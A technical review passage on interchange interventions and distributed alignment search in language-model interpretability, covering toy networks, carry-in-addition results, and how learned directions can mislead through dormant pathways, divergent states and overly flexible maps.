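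In He and Wu's main example, the question is "Where is the football?" One module of the network, the source, stores who holds each object, and another, the receiver, stores where each person is and produces the answer. In the base input, the football is with Jeff, whose location is "the room", and Bill's location is the hospital. The donor input places Bill in the kitchen, holding the football. He and Wu replace the source's message in the base with its message from the donor. If the message has no effect, the network still outputs "room". If the source sends a finished answer, which they call relaying, the network outputs "kitchen". If the source sends the name Bill and the receiver looks up Bill's location in its own memory, the network outputs "hospital", which they call the hybrid answer. The holder's name is the intermediate quantity, like the country in a question about the capital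 of a landmark's country.

They used only cases in which the three answers differ, and chose them from the facts in the inputs without looking at the network's outputs. Then they checked the test on four small networks designed to compute the answer in a known way. In two of these, the receiver's output step could see only the source's message, so the source had to work out the answer. In the other two, the source sent the name and the receiver looked it up in its memory. All four networks answered every held-out question correctly, and all four depended on the message. The swap classified them correctly in all 4,096 cases, 1,024 per network. Few interpretability methods have been checked this way, and without such a check it is hard to know how far to trust a positive result.

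The main experiment used four trained versions of a language model with 6.9 million parameters, whose modules can communicate only through a workspace. Training supervised only the final answers, so the models were free to relay or to recombine. They answered 98% of held-out two-step questions correctly. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions and by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one module's facts. This shows that the models depend on the workspace for two-step questions, but not what passes through it. After a single message was swapped, the models gave the hybrid answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. They gave the donor's answer in 1.0% of cases and the base's in 0.7%.

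He and Wu also tested how the message affects the output. The receiver searches its memory with a query, a vector that determines which record it reads. If the message works by changing the query from Jeff to Bill, undoing that change should undo the swap. They left the donor's message in place but restored the queries from the untouched run, and the original output came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. In the reverse experiment, they kept the original message and inserted only the queries that the swap had produced. This reproduced the output of the full swap, again in 2,047 cases. Random changes of the same size to the queries left 93 to 97% of the swap's effect in place. The evidence therefore covers both the step where the source supplies a name and the step where the receiver uses it to choose a record.

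A standard swap, in which the donor's answer and the hybrid answer are the same, failed to distinguish two further models. The models had the same architecture and differed only in their training data. One was trained with the receiver's records scrambled, so that only the source could work out the answer. Both models answered nearly all held-out questions correctly and failed without the workspace. The standard swap moved both to the donor's answer every time. When the donor's answer and the hybrid answer differed, one model gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases and the other gave the hybrid answer in all 512.

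Swapping also detected use of the workspace that ablation almost missed. He and Wu trained two models with a second route between the modules, so that either route was sufficient. When they zeroed the workspace, the models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512. Swapping the message changed 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 when they added random noise of matching size.

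Most of these networks have few pathways, and the researchers knew all of them. The test closest to an ordinary case used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. The model first writes a name and later looks it up in a table of codes. Swapping the name's representation raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The effect is clear but much weaker than in the purpose-built models, and the researchers already knew that a name had to pass through the place where they made the swap.

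### Learning which direction to swap

Swapping a single neuron fails if the quantity lies along a direction instead. Suppose again that network A stores its sum and c in two neurons as

h₁ = 0.6s + 0.8c and h₂ = −0.8s + 0.6c.

The base then has the hidden state (6.2, −1.6) and the donor has (12.2, 0.4). Swapping only h₁ gives (12.2, −1.6). The last step reads this as a sum of 8.6 and a c of 8.8, and the output is about 75.7, which matches none of the predictions. The swap has to follow the direction r = (0.6, −0.8), along which the sum lies:

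h′ = h_base + r(r · h_donor − r · h_base) = (6.2, −1.6) + (0.6, −0.8) × (7 − 5) = (7.4, −3.2).

The last step reads this as a sum of 7 and a c of 4, and the output is 28.

In a trained network nobody knows r beforehand. Earlier researchers picked possible assignments by hand and tried them one after another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) replaced this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction, or several directions, by gradient descent:

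1. Start with a random rotation of the hidden state's coordinates, and reserve the first k rotated coordinates for the variable.
2. Rotate the hidden states of a base and a donor, copy the donor's first k coordinates into the base's state, and rotate back.
3. Run the rest of the network and calculate the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the answer predicted by the hypothesised algorithm.
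4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the loss. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat this for many pairs, then measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

If the columns of a matrix **R** are the k learned directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + **R**(**R**ᵀh_donor − **R**ᵀh_base).

Everything outside the k directions keeps its base value. The rotation and the choice of coordinates together form the alignment map. In the original method, the researcher has to choose k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k along with the rotation, using a mask over the rotated coordinates. *RAVEL* (2024) saves computation by learning only the k directions instead of the full rotation.

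The last step of the procedure matters because DAS trains on the same outcome it reports. If trained only on the pair above, it could learn a wrong direction that lowers the sum to about 3.26 and raises c to about 8.58, so that their product is still 28. This direction would fail on other pairs. Testing on held-out pairs exposes such coincidences but doesn't catch every false success, because DAS can learn any direction that makes the swaps work, including one that relies on pathways that are dormant when the network runs normally.

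In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested swaps on sums and differences up to 99. They used Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts text and images and writes numbers one digit at a time. They learned 22-dimensional subspaces of the 3,840-dimensional hidden state in a late layer. They chose 22 because it was the smallest size they tried that kept at least 90% of the effect of 32 dimensions. After a swap, the model wrote the donor's complete answer in 69 to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem came as text or as an image.

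In this set-up the predicted answer is the donor's answer, so the IIA alone can't distinguish a stored number from a digit that the model is about to write. Juan and colleagues therefore split each subspace into nine directions that directly affect the model's choice of the next digit and 13 that don't. They then took pairs of answers that share their first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only those 13 directions. The model still wrote the shared first digit, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit was the donor's. The model evidently computes the whole number early and stores the part it hasn't written yet.

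An alignment map may also work only for the kind of input it was learned from. A subspace that Juan and colleagues learned from text problems recovered only part of the effect when the same problems came as images, and vice versa. Recovery for the same operation, averaged over both directions, was 53.2%, and it rose to 91.4% after a rotation and a change of scale.

### Position and letter in multiple-choice questions

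*MIB* compares methods for finding a variable by how well their swaps work, leaving out pairs that the model gets wrong. One of its tasks is a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object. The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the correct option in the list, then looks up the letter next to it.

Position and letter are easy to confuse, because in an ordinary list the fourth option is always D. *MIB* separates them by changing the letters as well as the order. Suppose the correct option is the fourth in the base, labelled D, and the second in the donor, labelled Q. The second option in the base is labelled B. After the swap, the model answers D if the swap has no effect, Q if it transfers the letter, and B if it transfers the position.

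With DAS, swapping the position produced the predicted letter 93% of the time in the best layer of Gemma-2 2B, 91% in Llama-3.1 8B and 100% in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Swapping the letter itself succeeded 95 to 100% of the time. The models therefore appear to represent the position separately from the letter, as the algorithm requires. These figures are probably slightly too high, because they come from the best of many layers and the task has only about 100 training examples and 50 questions in each test set.

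The next table compares DAS with other ways to choose what to swap. Three of the alternatives each train a mask to select from a fixed set of neurons, sparse-autoencoder features or principal components (the directions along which the hidden states vary most). Whole-state patching replaces everything at the site and needs no training. The numbers are IIA in the best layer, in percent.

| What the swap replaces | Position, Gemma-2 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
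|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 93 | 91 | 35 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 84 | 73 | 43 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 81 | 74 | 44 | 56 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 65 | 65 | 44 | 55 |
| The whole hidden state | 77 | 68 | 35 | 45 |

DAS did best on most of the benchmark's tasks, but it has an advantage because it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the hypothesised algorithm. Sparse-autoencoder features were no better than neurons, and for the position they were clearly worse. This counts against training an autoencoder when the variable is already known. But "neuron" in *MIB* means any single coordinate of a hidden state, here one that passes between layers, where no axis is special, so the comparison doesn't show how the neurons inside an MLP would have done.

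Whole-state patching can do well in a layer where the position is already present and the letter is not, but it can't separate two variables that share a layer. This limitation appears in another task, which uses cities whose country, continent and language the models can correctly give. Half of the test questions are about the attribute the swap should change, and half are about one it should leave unchanged. Replacing a city's entire state changes all three attributes, and the best-layer scores for whole-state patching were only 53 to 62%, while DAS reached 64 to 85%.

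### The carry in two-digit addition

The worst results in *MIB* came from addition. The hypothesised algorithm is the one taught in school. It adds the ones digits, writes down the last digit of the sum, and sets a carry variable to 1 if the sum is 10 or more. It then computes the tens digit of the answer from the two tens digits and the carry.

For the base input, 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For the donor input, 30 + 47, the carry is 0 and the answer is 77. If the swap transfers only the carry, the model should answer 32. This pair meets the requirement that the three outcomes give different answers, since a swap with no effect gives 42 and one that copies the donor's answer gives 77.

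The carry differs in about half of the random pairs that make up half of the benchmark, and in all of the remaining pairs, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. A site with no effect on the output would therefore score about 25%. With DAS, the best layer reached 35% in Gemma-2, the same as whole-state patching, and 65% in Llama-3.1. *MIB* treats all the Gemma-2 scores as chance level, including the 43% and 44% for masks, and reports only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. It suggests that the models differ because Llama-3.1 reads a multi-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2 reads each digit separately.

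One team in the contest described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search (DAS) during training. For Llama-3.1, the best-layer score rose from 64 to 79% for a city's country and from 70 to 79% for its language, but stayed at 65% for the carry in addition.

### Why the carry may be missing

The model may hold the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a map that is only slightly more flexible than the one in DAS. It rotates the hidden state, applies any invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and then swaps one of them. In Llama-3.1 8B, these swaps changed the tens digit as a carry should. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions, the model still solved 98.8% of the additions, compared with 99.1% before and an average of 99.12%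 after removing random pairs of dimensions. Removing a carry that the model needs should lower accuracy more than this. The paper acknowledges that a backup could have compensated, but the map probably found a way to control the tens digit that the model does not normally use.

Alternatively, the model might add without computing a carry. For instance, it could represent numbers as positions on a circle with 100 places, where 17 is an angle of 61.2 degrees and 25 an angle of 90 degrees. The two angles add up to 151.2 degrees, the position of 42. If this angle is read too coarsely to give the exact number, a second circle with ten places can supply the last digit. The model would get the right answer without any variable that represents whether 7 + 5 exceeds 9, so a swap aimed at the carry would have nothing to transfer.

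Some evidence supports circles like these. Earlier studies found periodic features for numbers in language models, directions along which the activation rises and falls as the number grows. Juan and colleagues measured how much of a swap's effect comes from the 11 most periodic directions in their subspaces. Those directions accounted for 84% of the effect in Llama-3.1 8B, the model with the faint carry result, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B. This shows how the models store an answer shortly before writing it, but other mechanisms could produce the same storage. The difference between the two models also suggests that no single account of addition will fit every model.

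*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a different arrangement, in which separate groups of MLP neurons handle each digit of the answer. A swap can test whether a digit's group also passes on the carry. The base 347 + 231 gives 578, and the donor 347 + 482 gives 829, with a carry from the tens to the hundreds. If the tens group doesn't pass on the carry, swapping in only that group's values from the donor should change the answer to 528. If it does, the answer should be 628.

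Models' mistakes do look like carry mistakes. In *The Shape of Addition*, the hidden states behind answers that are off by one carry lie along a continuous path, while those behind other errors are scattered. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined long additions, where difficult carries occur in about a fifth of the columns. Errors at these carries often fit a simple pattern in which each carry goes wrong with the same probability p, independently of the rest. A problem with n difficult carries is then answered correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.86 for p = 0.01 and n = 15. Some of the tested models did not fit this pattern. These findings suggest that something in the models functions as a carry in each column, but they don't show that it is a yes-or-no variable at one site. A continuous path in the hidden states would fit a graded quantity just as well.

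*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also reports a failure to isolate the carry. Neither intervening on a learned subspace with several dimensions nor transferring the hidden states of short stretches of text supported a simple account of carrying. Written working had a much clearer effect. One model answered 89% of the problems correctly after its complete written working, and 19% after two-thirds of it. When a model writes out its steps, the text can hold the carry, so there may be less need for a hidden unit to do so.

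None of these models has been shown to use the school algorithm, and the 65% for Llama-3.1 is weak evidence that it does. A breakdown of the other 35% would help. Unchanged answers would suggest that the directions miss part of the carry, while changes to the ones digit would suggest that they also contain something else.

### No predicted answers in 384 swaps

Swaps can also fail completely. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. In one test, the model has to count objects, apply two changes in turn, such as adding two and then three, and give the final count. Qwen3.5-9B, another Alibaba model, reported the starting count correctly in 100 of 160 problems when asked for it directly. It still got the final count wrong in 50 of those 100, but it got all 50 right when the prompt stated the starting count.

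Zhang and Lu used text-only versions of the problems to look for the count after the first change. They replaced the entire hidden state at one token and one layer with its counterpart from a donor. In their example, the base has an intermediate count of 2 and then adds 3, for an answer of 5. The donor has an intermediate count of 12 and a final answer of 11. If the swap transfers the intermediate count, the model should answer 12 + 3 = 15, which neither input would give alone.

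None of Zhang and Lu's 384 swaps produced the predicted answer. This is weaker evidence than 384 independent tests would provide, because Zhang and Lu used only 16 pairs of problems and repeated the swap on each at eight layers and three token positions. The swaps changed 13 answers but did not reliably raise the probability of the predicted answer. Putting a state's own value back left the answer unchanged in all 128 trials, so the procedure itself did no damage.

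The 48 swaps at the last of the eight layers presumably could not have changed the answer. In a companion experiment on the same model, replacing a token's state at that layer changed the probability of the correct answer by exactly zero every time, as expected if no later layer remains to carry the altered state to the position where the model produces its answer. At the earlier layers, the base's numbers and instructions were still available at all the other tokens, and the model might have recomputed the count from those.

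Zhang and Lu therefore draw a conclusion only about whether a single token's state holds the intermediate count. The count could be spread over several tokens, or the model might go from the starting count to the final one without forming an intermediate count. A control that ought to succeed would narrow this down. For example, the researchers could swap the states of all the tokens that describe the starting count and the first change, at an early layer, and leave the second change alone. If the model then answered 15, that would show that the method works and that the single-token sites were the wrong place to look. If it still answered 5, the result of zero in 384 would be weak evidence about where the count is.

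## When a successful swap misleads

A swap shows what a network does after someone has altered its hidden state, which can differ from what the researcher wants to know, namely what the network does without interference. The risk of being misled is greatest with distributed alignment search (DAS), because its training rewards any swap that succeeds, regardless of how it does so.

### A dormant pathway

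Network B adds ac and bc and never computes a + b. Suppose we add two hidden units to it. The first, u, computes a + b but has an outgoing weight of zero. The second, v, has an outgoing weight of 8 but is zero on every input. Neither unit affects B's answers.

The pair (u, v) is (5, 0) on the base (2, 3, 4) and (7, 0) on the donor (1, 6, 10). If B added first and then multiplied, swapping in the donor's sum would change the answer from 20 to 28.

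| What the swap replaces | (u, v) after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| u alone | (7, 0) | 20 |
| v alone | (5, 0) | 20 |
| Both units | (7, 0) | 20 |
| The diagonal direction | (6, 1) | 28 |

The diagonal is the direction r = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along it moves the pair by r(r · (2, 0)) = (1, 1), so v rises from 0 to 1 and adds 8 to the output. Only u differs between the two inputs, yet the swap changes the output only through v. The result is exactly what we would expect from a network that adds first, even though B does not add first.

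Varying c would expose this mistake, because the same swap on the base (2, 3, 5) gives 33 instead of 35. In a language model, though, varied inputs may not be enough, because DAS searches thousands of dimensions and can exploit non-linear later layers.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and looked for it in GPT-2 small. They used the task in which Mary and John go to the store, John gives something away and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. The model does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. The researchers trained DAS to find one direction for this position in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the hidden state after that layer. The MLP's 3,072 activations affect the rest of the model only through 768 output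 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected, as u is.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above 100% it is reversed.

| What the swap replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
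| Everything at the site | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the effect mostly disappears without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly helps the model instead of misleading it. No part of the hidden state is strictly disconnected, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three important attention heads do not read. All three swaps have similar effects in the hidden state. Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because they tested on new names and sentence templates. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist in an MLP that has learned nothing about the task.

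They recommend using DAS on the hidden states between layers, through which all the information at a token must pass, and confirming any result with other kinds of evidence.

### Illusion or latent structure?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Their technical objection concerns a toy network from Makelov et al.'s paper, in which three hidden units hold (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. When they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, the swap kept only 20% of its effect. With x = 1 on the base and 5 on the donor, the output became 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject the third unit even though it carries x to the output.

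The objection depends on how one carries out the test. The remaining part of the direction is a vector of length 0.45, and Wu and colleagues used it at that length. Rescaling it to length 1, as a swap normally requires, brings the output back to 5, although they expected this to reduce the effect further. But the misleading diagonal of the first two units also passes the rescaled test, because the output is a single number and only one direction, (0, 2, 1), can affect it. This toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works, whereas an MLP with 768 outputs gives the test more to distinguish.

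Their objections to the language-model results are stronger. The direction in the MLP made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. For the hidden state, they reproduced an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 70%. A swap can halve a small preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues still consider the 46.7% important, because several components often carry the same signal and three contributions of that size would change the prediction.

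A second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, used a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the donor's answer.

If solid cases are found, Wu and colleagues would regard them as "latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues accept that an MLP could contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel out, so that swapping one of them reveals a real signal, but they find this unlikely, partly because the directions also appear with random weights. The disagreement matters little for a claim about an intermediate quantity, because either way, swapping the MLP's whole activation does not transfer the name's position. Success along one direction is therefore no evidence that the MLP passes the position on in normal operation.

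### Why a part can do more than the whole

Learned directions often change the output more than the hidden state that contains them, even where the whole state does have an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let **Δ** be the difference between the donor's hidden state and the base's, and let **w** be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. If the effect of curvature is small, swapping the whole state changes the output by **w** · **Δ**. Now split **Δ** into two parts at right angles to each other:

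**w** · **Δ** = **w** · **Δ**₁ + **w** · **Δ**₂.

The effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other moves the output in the opposite direction.

For example, let **Δ** = (1, 0) and **w** = (1, 1), so that swapping the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between **Δ** and **w** moves the state by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by about 1.21. The remaining change is (0.146, −0.354), which lowers the output by 0.21. The two inputs have the same second coordinate, but the first change moves the state along it and the remaining change moves it back. If **w** is (0, 1) instead, this is the dormant pathway again, where swapping the whole state leaves the output unchanged but swapping along the halfway direction raises it by 0.5.

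If the angle between **Δ** and **w** is θ, the largest effect that one direction can have is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last hidden state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle the formula gives 3.3.

They measured outputs by the log odds of the donor's answer over the base's, and defined the total effect as the change in this measure when the donor's input replaces the whole base input. Swapping the whole last hidden state has exactly the total effect, since nothing else reaches the output. On one task, completing a short film review, swapping along directions learned by DAS had 2.0 to 4.8 times the total effect across six small models. In fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a search found any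 direction that could.

The training objective explains most of the excess, because the usual DAS loss keeps falling as the swap pushes the output further. When Tanyel and Ayvaz restarted from the same initial directions with a squared error that penalises any departure from the total effect, the learned directions' effects ended up a median of 3.0% away from it. Within the limit set by the network, the objective determines how large an effect the learned direction produces.

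Inside the network, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, each a combination of a layer and a part of the sentence. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small (median 0.04 times the total effect). They came largely from attention, because a learned direction can make the last token attend more to the altered site. Holding all later attention at its values from the base run removed 75% of the summed DAS effect at these sites, but 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching across all sites.

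Using the total effect as the target for the squared error does not solve the problem at these earlier sites, because each site passes on only part of that effect. Using the effect of patching the whole state at the same site does bring the effect of patching the direction close to it. But training produces that agreement, so it is not evidence that the direction is right.

### Comparing a learned effect with the whole state

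Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for every learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone and in combination with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
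3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the swap with attention held fixed. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the film review, as multiples of the total effect.

| Site of the swap | Whole state | DAS | Ratio | Share of the DAS effect that fixed attention removes |
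|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | – | 88% |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 0% |

The comparison shows that the whole state at "cherished" has only about a tenth of the total effect, although DAS alone would make "cherished" look more important than "sweet".

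A ratio above 1 does not prove that a direction is wrong. The direction in GPT-2's hidden state that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also scored higher than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). The excess may not show up in IIA, because a learned direction can't score higher than whole-state patching that already gets every pair right.

The check also needs suitable pairs of inputs. With the base (2, 3, 4) and the donor (1, 6, 10), swapping network A's entire hidden layer transfers c as well as the sum and gives 70, so it can't serve as a reference for swapping the sum alone, which should give 28. With the donor (1, 6, 4), which has the same c as the base, swapping the whole state should give 28, as should swapping only the sum's direction. A researcher can use pairs with the same c to check for an excess, and pairs with different values of c to check which variable the swap transfers.

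### States that the network never produces

After a swap, the hidden state is part donor and part base, and the combination may never occur on a real input. Suppose a network stores a quantity on a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such states unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. In the paper's measurements on language models, adding average differences, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder and swapping learned subspaces all moved the states away from their natural distribution.

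Whether an unnatural state matters depends on the claim. The unnatural part can't affect the output if it lies in directions that later layers don't use, or if the swap changes the size of a number and later layers use only its sign. Such a swap can still support the claim that a direction controls the output, but it might mislead someone studying individual weights in the next layer.

Divergence is harmful when it switches on something that is normally off. In an example from Grant and colleagues, inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

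ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

which is zero for all four states. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B state. The first one becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's activation rises to 0.5. The network now outputs class A, as the researcher intended, but only because of a unit that is never active on real inputs. The second class B state also changes to class A, this time through a unit that class A normally uses. The two successes look the same from the outside.

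The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. When Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, the altered state produced A in some contexts and C in others, including some where the network would not normally output C. They therefore recommend testing swaps in many contexts and reporting how far the altered states diverge.

One way to measure this is to compare the altered state with the states produced by ordinary inputs on which the variables have the values the swap should create. For the swap in network A, these are inputs with a sum of 7 and c = 4, such as (3, 4, 4), and the altered state should look like theirs. In the dormant pathway example, it would not, because v is 1 after the swap and 0 on every real input. The size of the change is less informative. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a swap along one direction can activate a dormant pathway even though it never moves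 the state further than the whole difference between base and donor.

Grant and colleagues turned this comparison into a training penalty for DAS, based on the distance and angle between the altered state and the average of matching natural states. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial task, training on the penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also transferred better to a part of the task left out of their training. But a hidden pathway may still be active when divergence is lower, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless.

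### Maps that do the computing themselves

DAS restricts the alignment map to a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that without a restriction like this, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet fairly weak conditions. Different inputs must produce different hidden states, and the later layers must be able to produce every output from some hidden state. Their definitions also require that the network and the algorithm give the same answers on ordinary inputs, and that the map respects the order in which each computes its values.

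Network B shows how such a map can succeed. Suppose that its hidden layer holds p = ac, q = bc and c, and that its last step adds p and q. Use the map

(p, q, c) → ((p + q)/c, p, c).

The first number on the right is a + b. On the base (2, 3, 4), the map turns (8, 12, 4) into (5, 8, 4). Replacing the 5 with the donor's 7 and reversing the map gives q = 7 × 4 − 8 = 20, so the hidden state becomes (8, 20, 4) and the output is 28. The swap produces the predicted output for every pair in which c is not zero, so the IIA for "add, then multiply" is 100%. But the map, not B, computes a + b, and reversing the map gives a hidden state that makes B produce the required output. Checking for divergence does not reveal this, because B itself produces the state (8, 20, 4) on the input (2, 5, 4).

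The experiments went further than the theorem, since they included networks that could not do the task. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on the Mary-and-John task in language models whose weights were still random. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't solve the task. In other small networks with random weights, non-linear maps reached an IIA of over 80%. In the original DAS experiments, the first layer was easier to align with the algorithm than later ones, but this real difference vanished with flexible maps.

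### Linear maps, held-out inputs and untrained networks

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which would rule out the map for network B because that map relies on division. B's last step is an addition, so after any linear swap the output is a donor term plus a base term. The predicted output is the donor's sum times the base's c, which no such addition can match when both vary.

Restricting the search to linear maps may miss little in language models. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causally used variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly, and a linear map could miss them.

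A swap can mislead even when the map is linear. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that linear maps can imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features. In one of their tasks, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. They do not rule out flexible maps, since rotations fail on some tasks, but they conclude that a more flexible map requires more checks for false pathways. A single direction, which is even less flexible, is enough to produce the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured.

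Testing on held-out inputs, another common defence, rules out a map that has memorised its training pairs. The map for network B would still pass because it works on every input with c ≠ 0. The excess in DAS can also persist on held-out inputs. With two names and new sentence templates, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 13 cases of the Mary-and-John task. On test prompts from *RAVEL* about cities and other entities, it did so in 223 of the 224 cases where a larger effect was possible. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences differed more from the training sentences.

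A control with an untrained network tests the map's contribution more directly. If the same kind of map does equally well on random weights, its success is not evidence of what the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect IIA became simpler as training progressed, so comparing trained and untrained networks at a fixed level of map complexity can be informative. But this controls for the network as a whole and, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note, can't show whether the trained network passes the variable through a particular site. Whole-state patching measures that, so the two controls complement each other. Researchers should fix the kind of map before running either one.

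### Changing the next word but not the answer

A swap that works through a real pathway can also support the wrong conclusion if it transfers a different variable from the one intended. When a language model reasons in writing, it often names several candidates before settling on one, so a hidden state from the middle of the reasoning may hold the candidate the model is about to mention rather than the one it will choose.

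Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with Qwen3.5-4B on artificial reasoning problems. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced its hidden state at layer 20 with the state from just before it named another. The table shows how often the next mention became the second candidate.

| Replacement state | Next mention became the other candidate |
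|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| From just before the other candidate | 70.0% |
| From a random position in the same text | 8.6% |
| Original state plus noise of the same size | 0.3% |

The final answer changed in just 0.5% of the swaps, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. A researcher who scored only the next mention would have missed this and concluded that the state carries the model's answer.

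Probes of the last layer showed a similar split. When the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one, the probes recovered the candidate it would name next 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the chance level of 18.6%.

Han and colleagues call the swap experiment exploratory. They point out that a state just before a word must contain whatever the model needs to produce that word, so the 70% is not surprising. The unchanged final answers are also hard to interpret, because the researchers had no intervention that reliably changed them. When they tried to steer the model towards a different final answer at the point where it writes one, none of 400 answers changed.

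Probes do not always detect the next mention better than the final answer. In Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, probes beat their baseline by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and by 23.0 for the next option mentioned. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. Researchers should therefore score a swap in written reasoning on both the next mention and the final answer, and include a positive control to show that the method can change each.

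## When the evidence supports a compositional interpretation

Networks A and B both compute (a + b)c, so "add, then multiply" predicts the answers of both, but only A works that way. A compositional interpretation makes one claim about a network's answers and another about its parts, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### The claim in symbols

Let x stand for the inputs that determine the intermediate quantity, and r for the remaining inputs. In network A, x is the pair (a, b) and r is c. The interpretation proposes a function h that computes the quantity from x, and a function g that computes the output from the quantity and r. For A these are h(a, b) = a + b and g(s, c) = sc. If N is the network's output, the claim about its answers is

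N(x, r) ≈ g(h(x), r).

Network B satisfies this exactly. The rest of the claim concerns a chosen part of the network, such as one unit. Let u(x, r) be that part's activation, and let π be the readout that turns an activation into a value of the quantity. For a unit that stores αs + β, π subtracts β and divides by α. Two statements must then hold:

π(u(x, r)) ≈ h(x)

N(x, r; u ← u′) ≈ g(π(u′), r)

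The first statement means that the part carries the quantity. In the second, u ← u′ means that a researcher replaces the part's activation with u′, its activation on another input. The second statement means that the rest of the network computes g from whatever value the part then carries. Both must hold for every input in a stated range. Together they imply the claim about the answers, because u′ can also be the part's original activation.

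### Causal abstraction

The general theory behind these statements is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule that computes each variable from others, and an intervention replaces some of those rules with fixed values.

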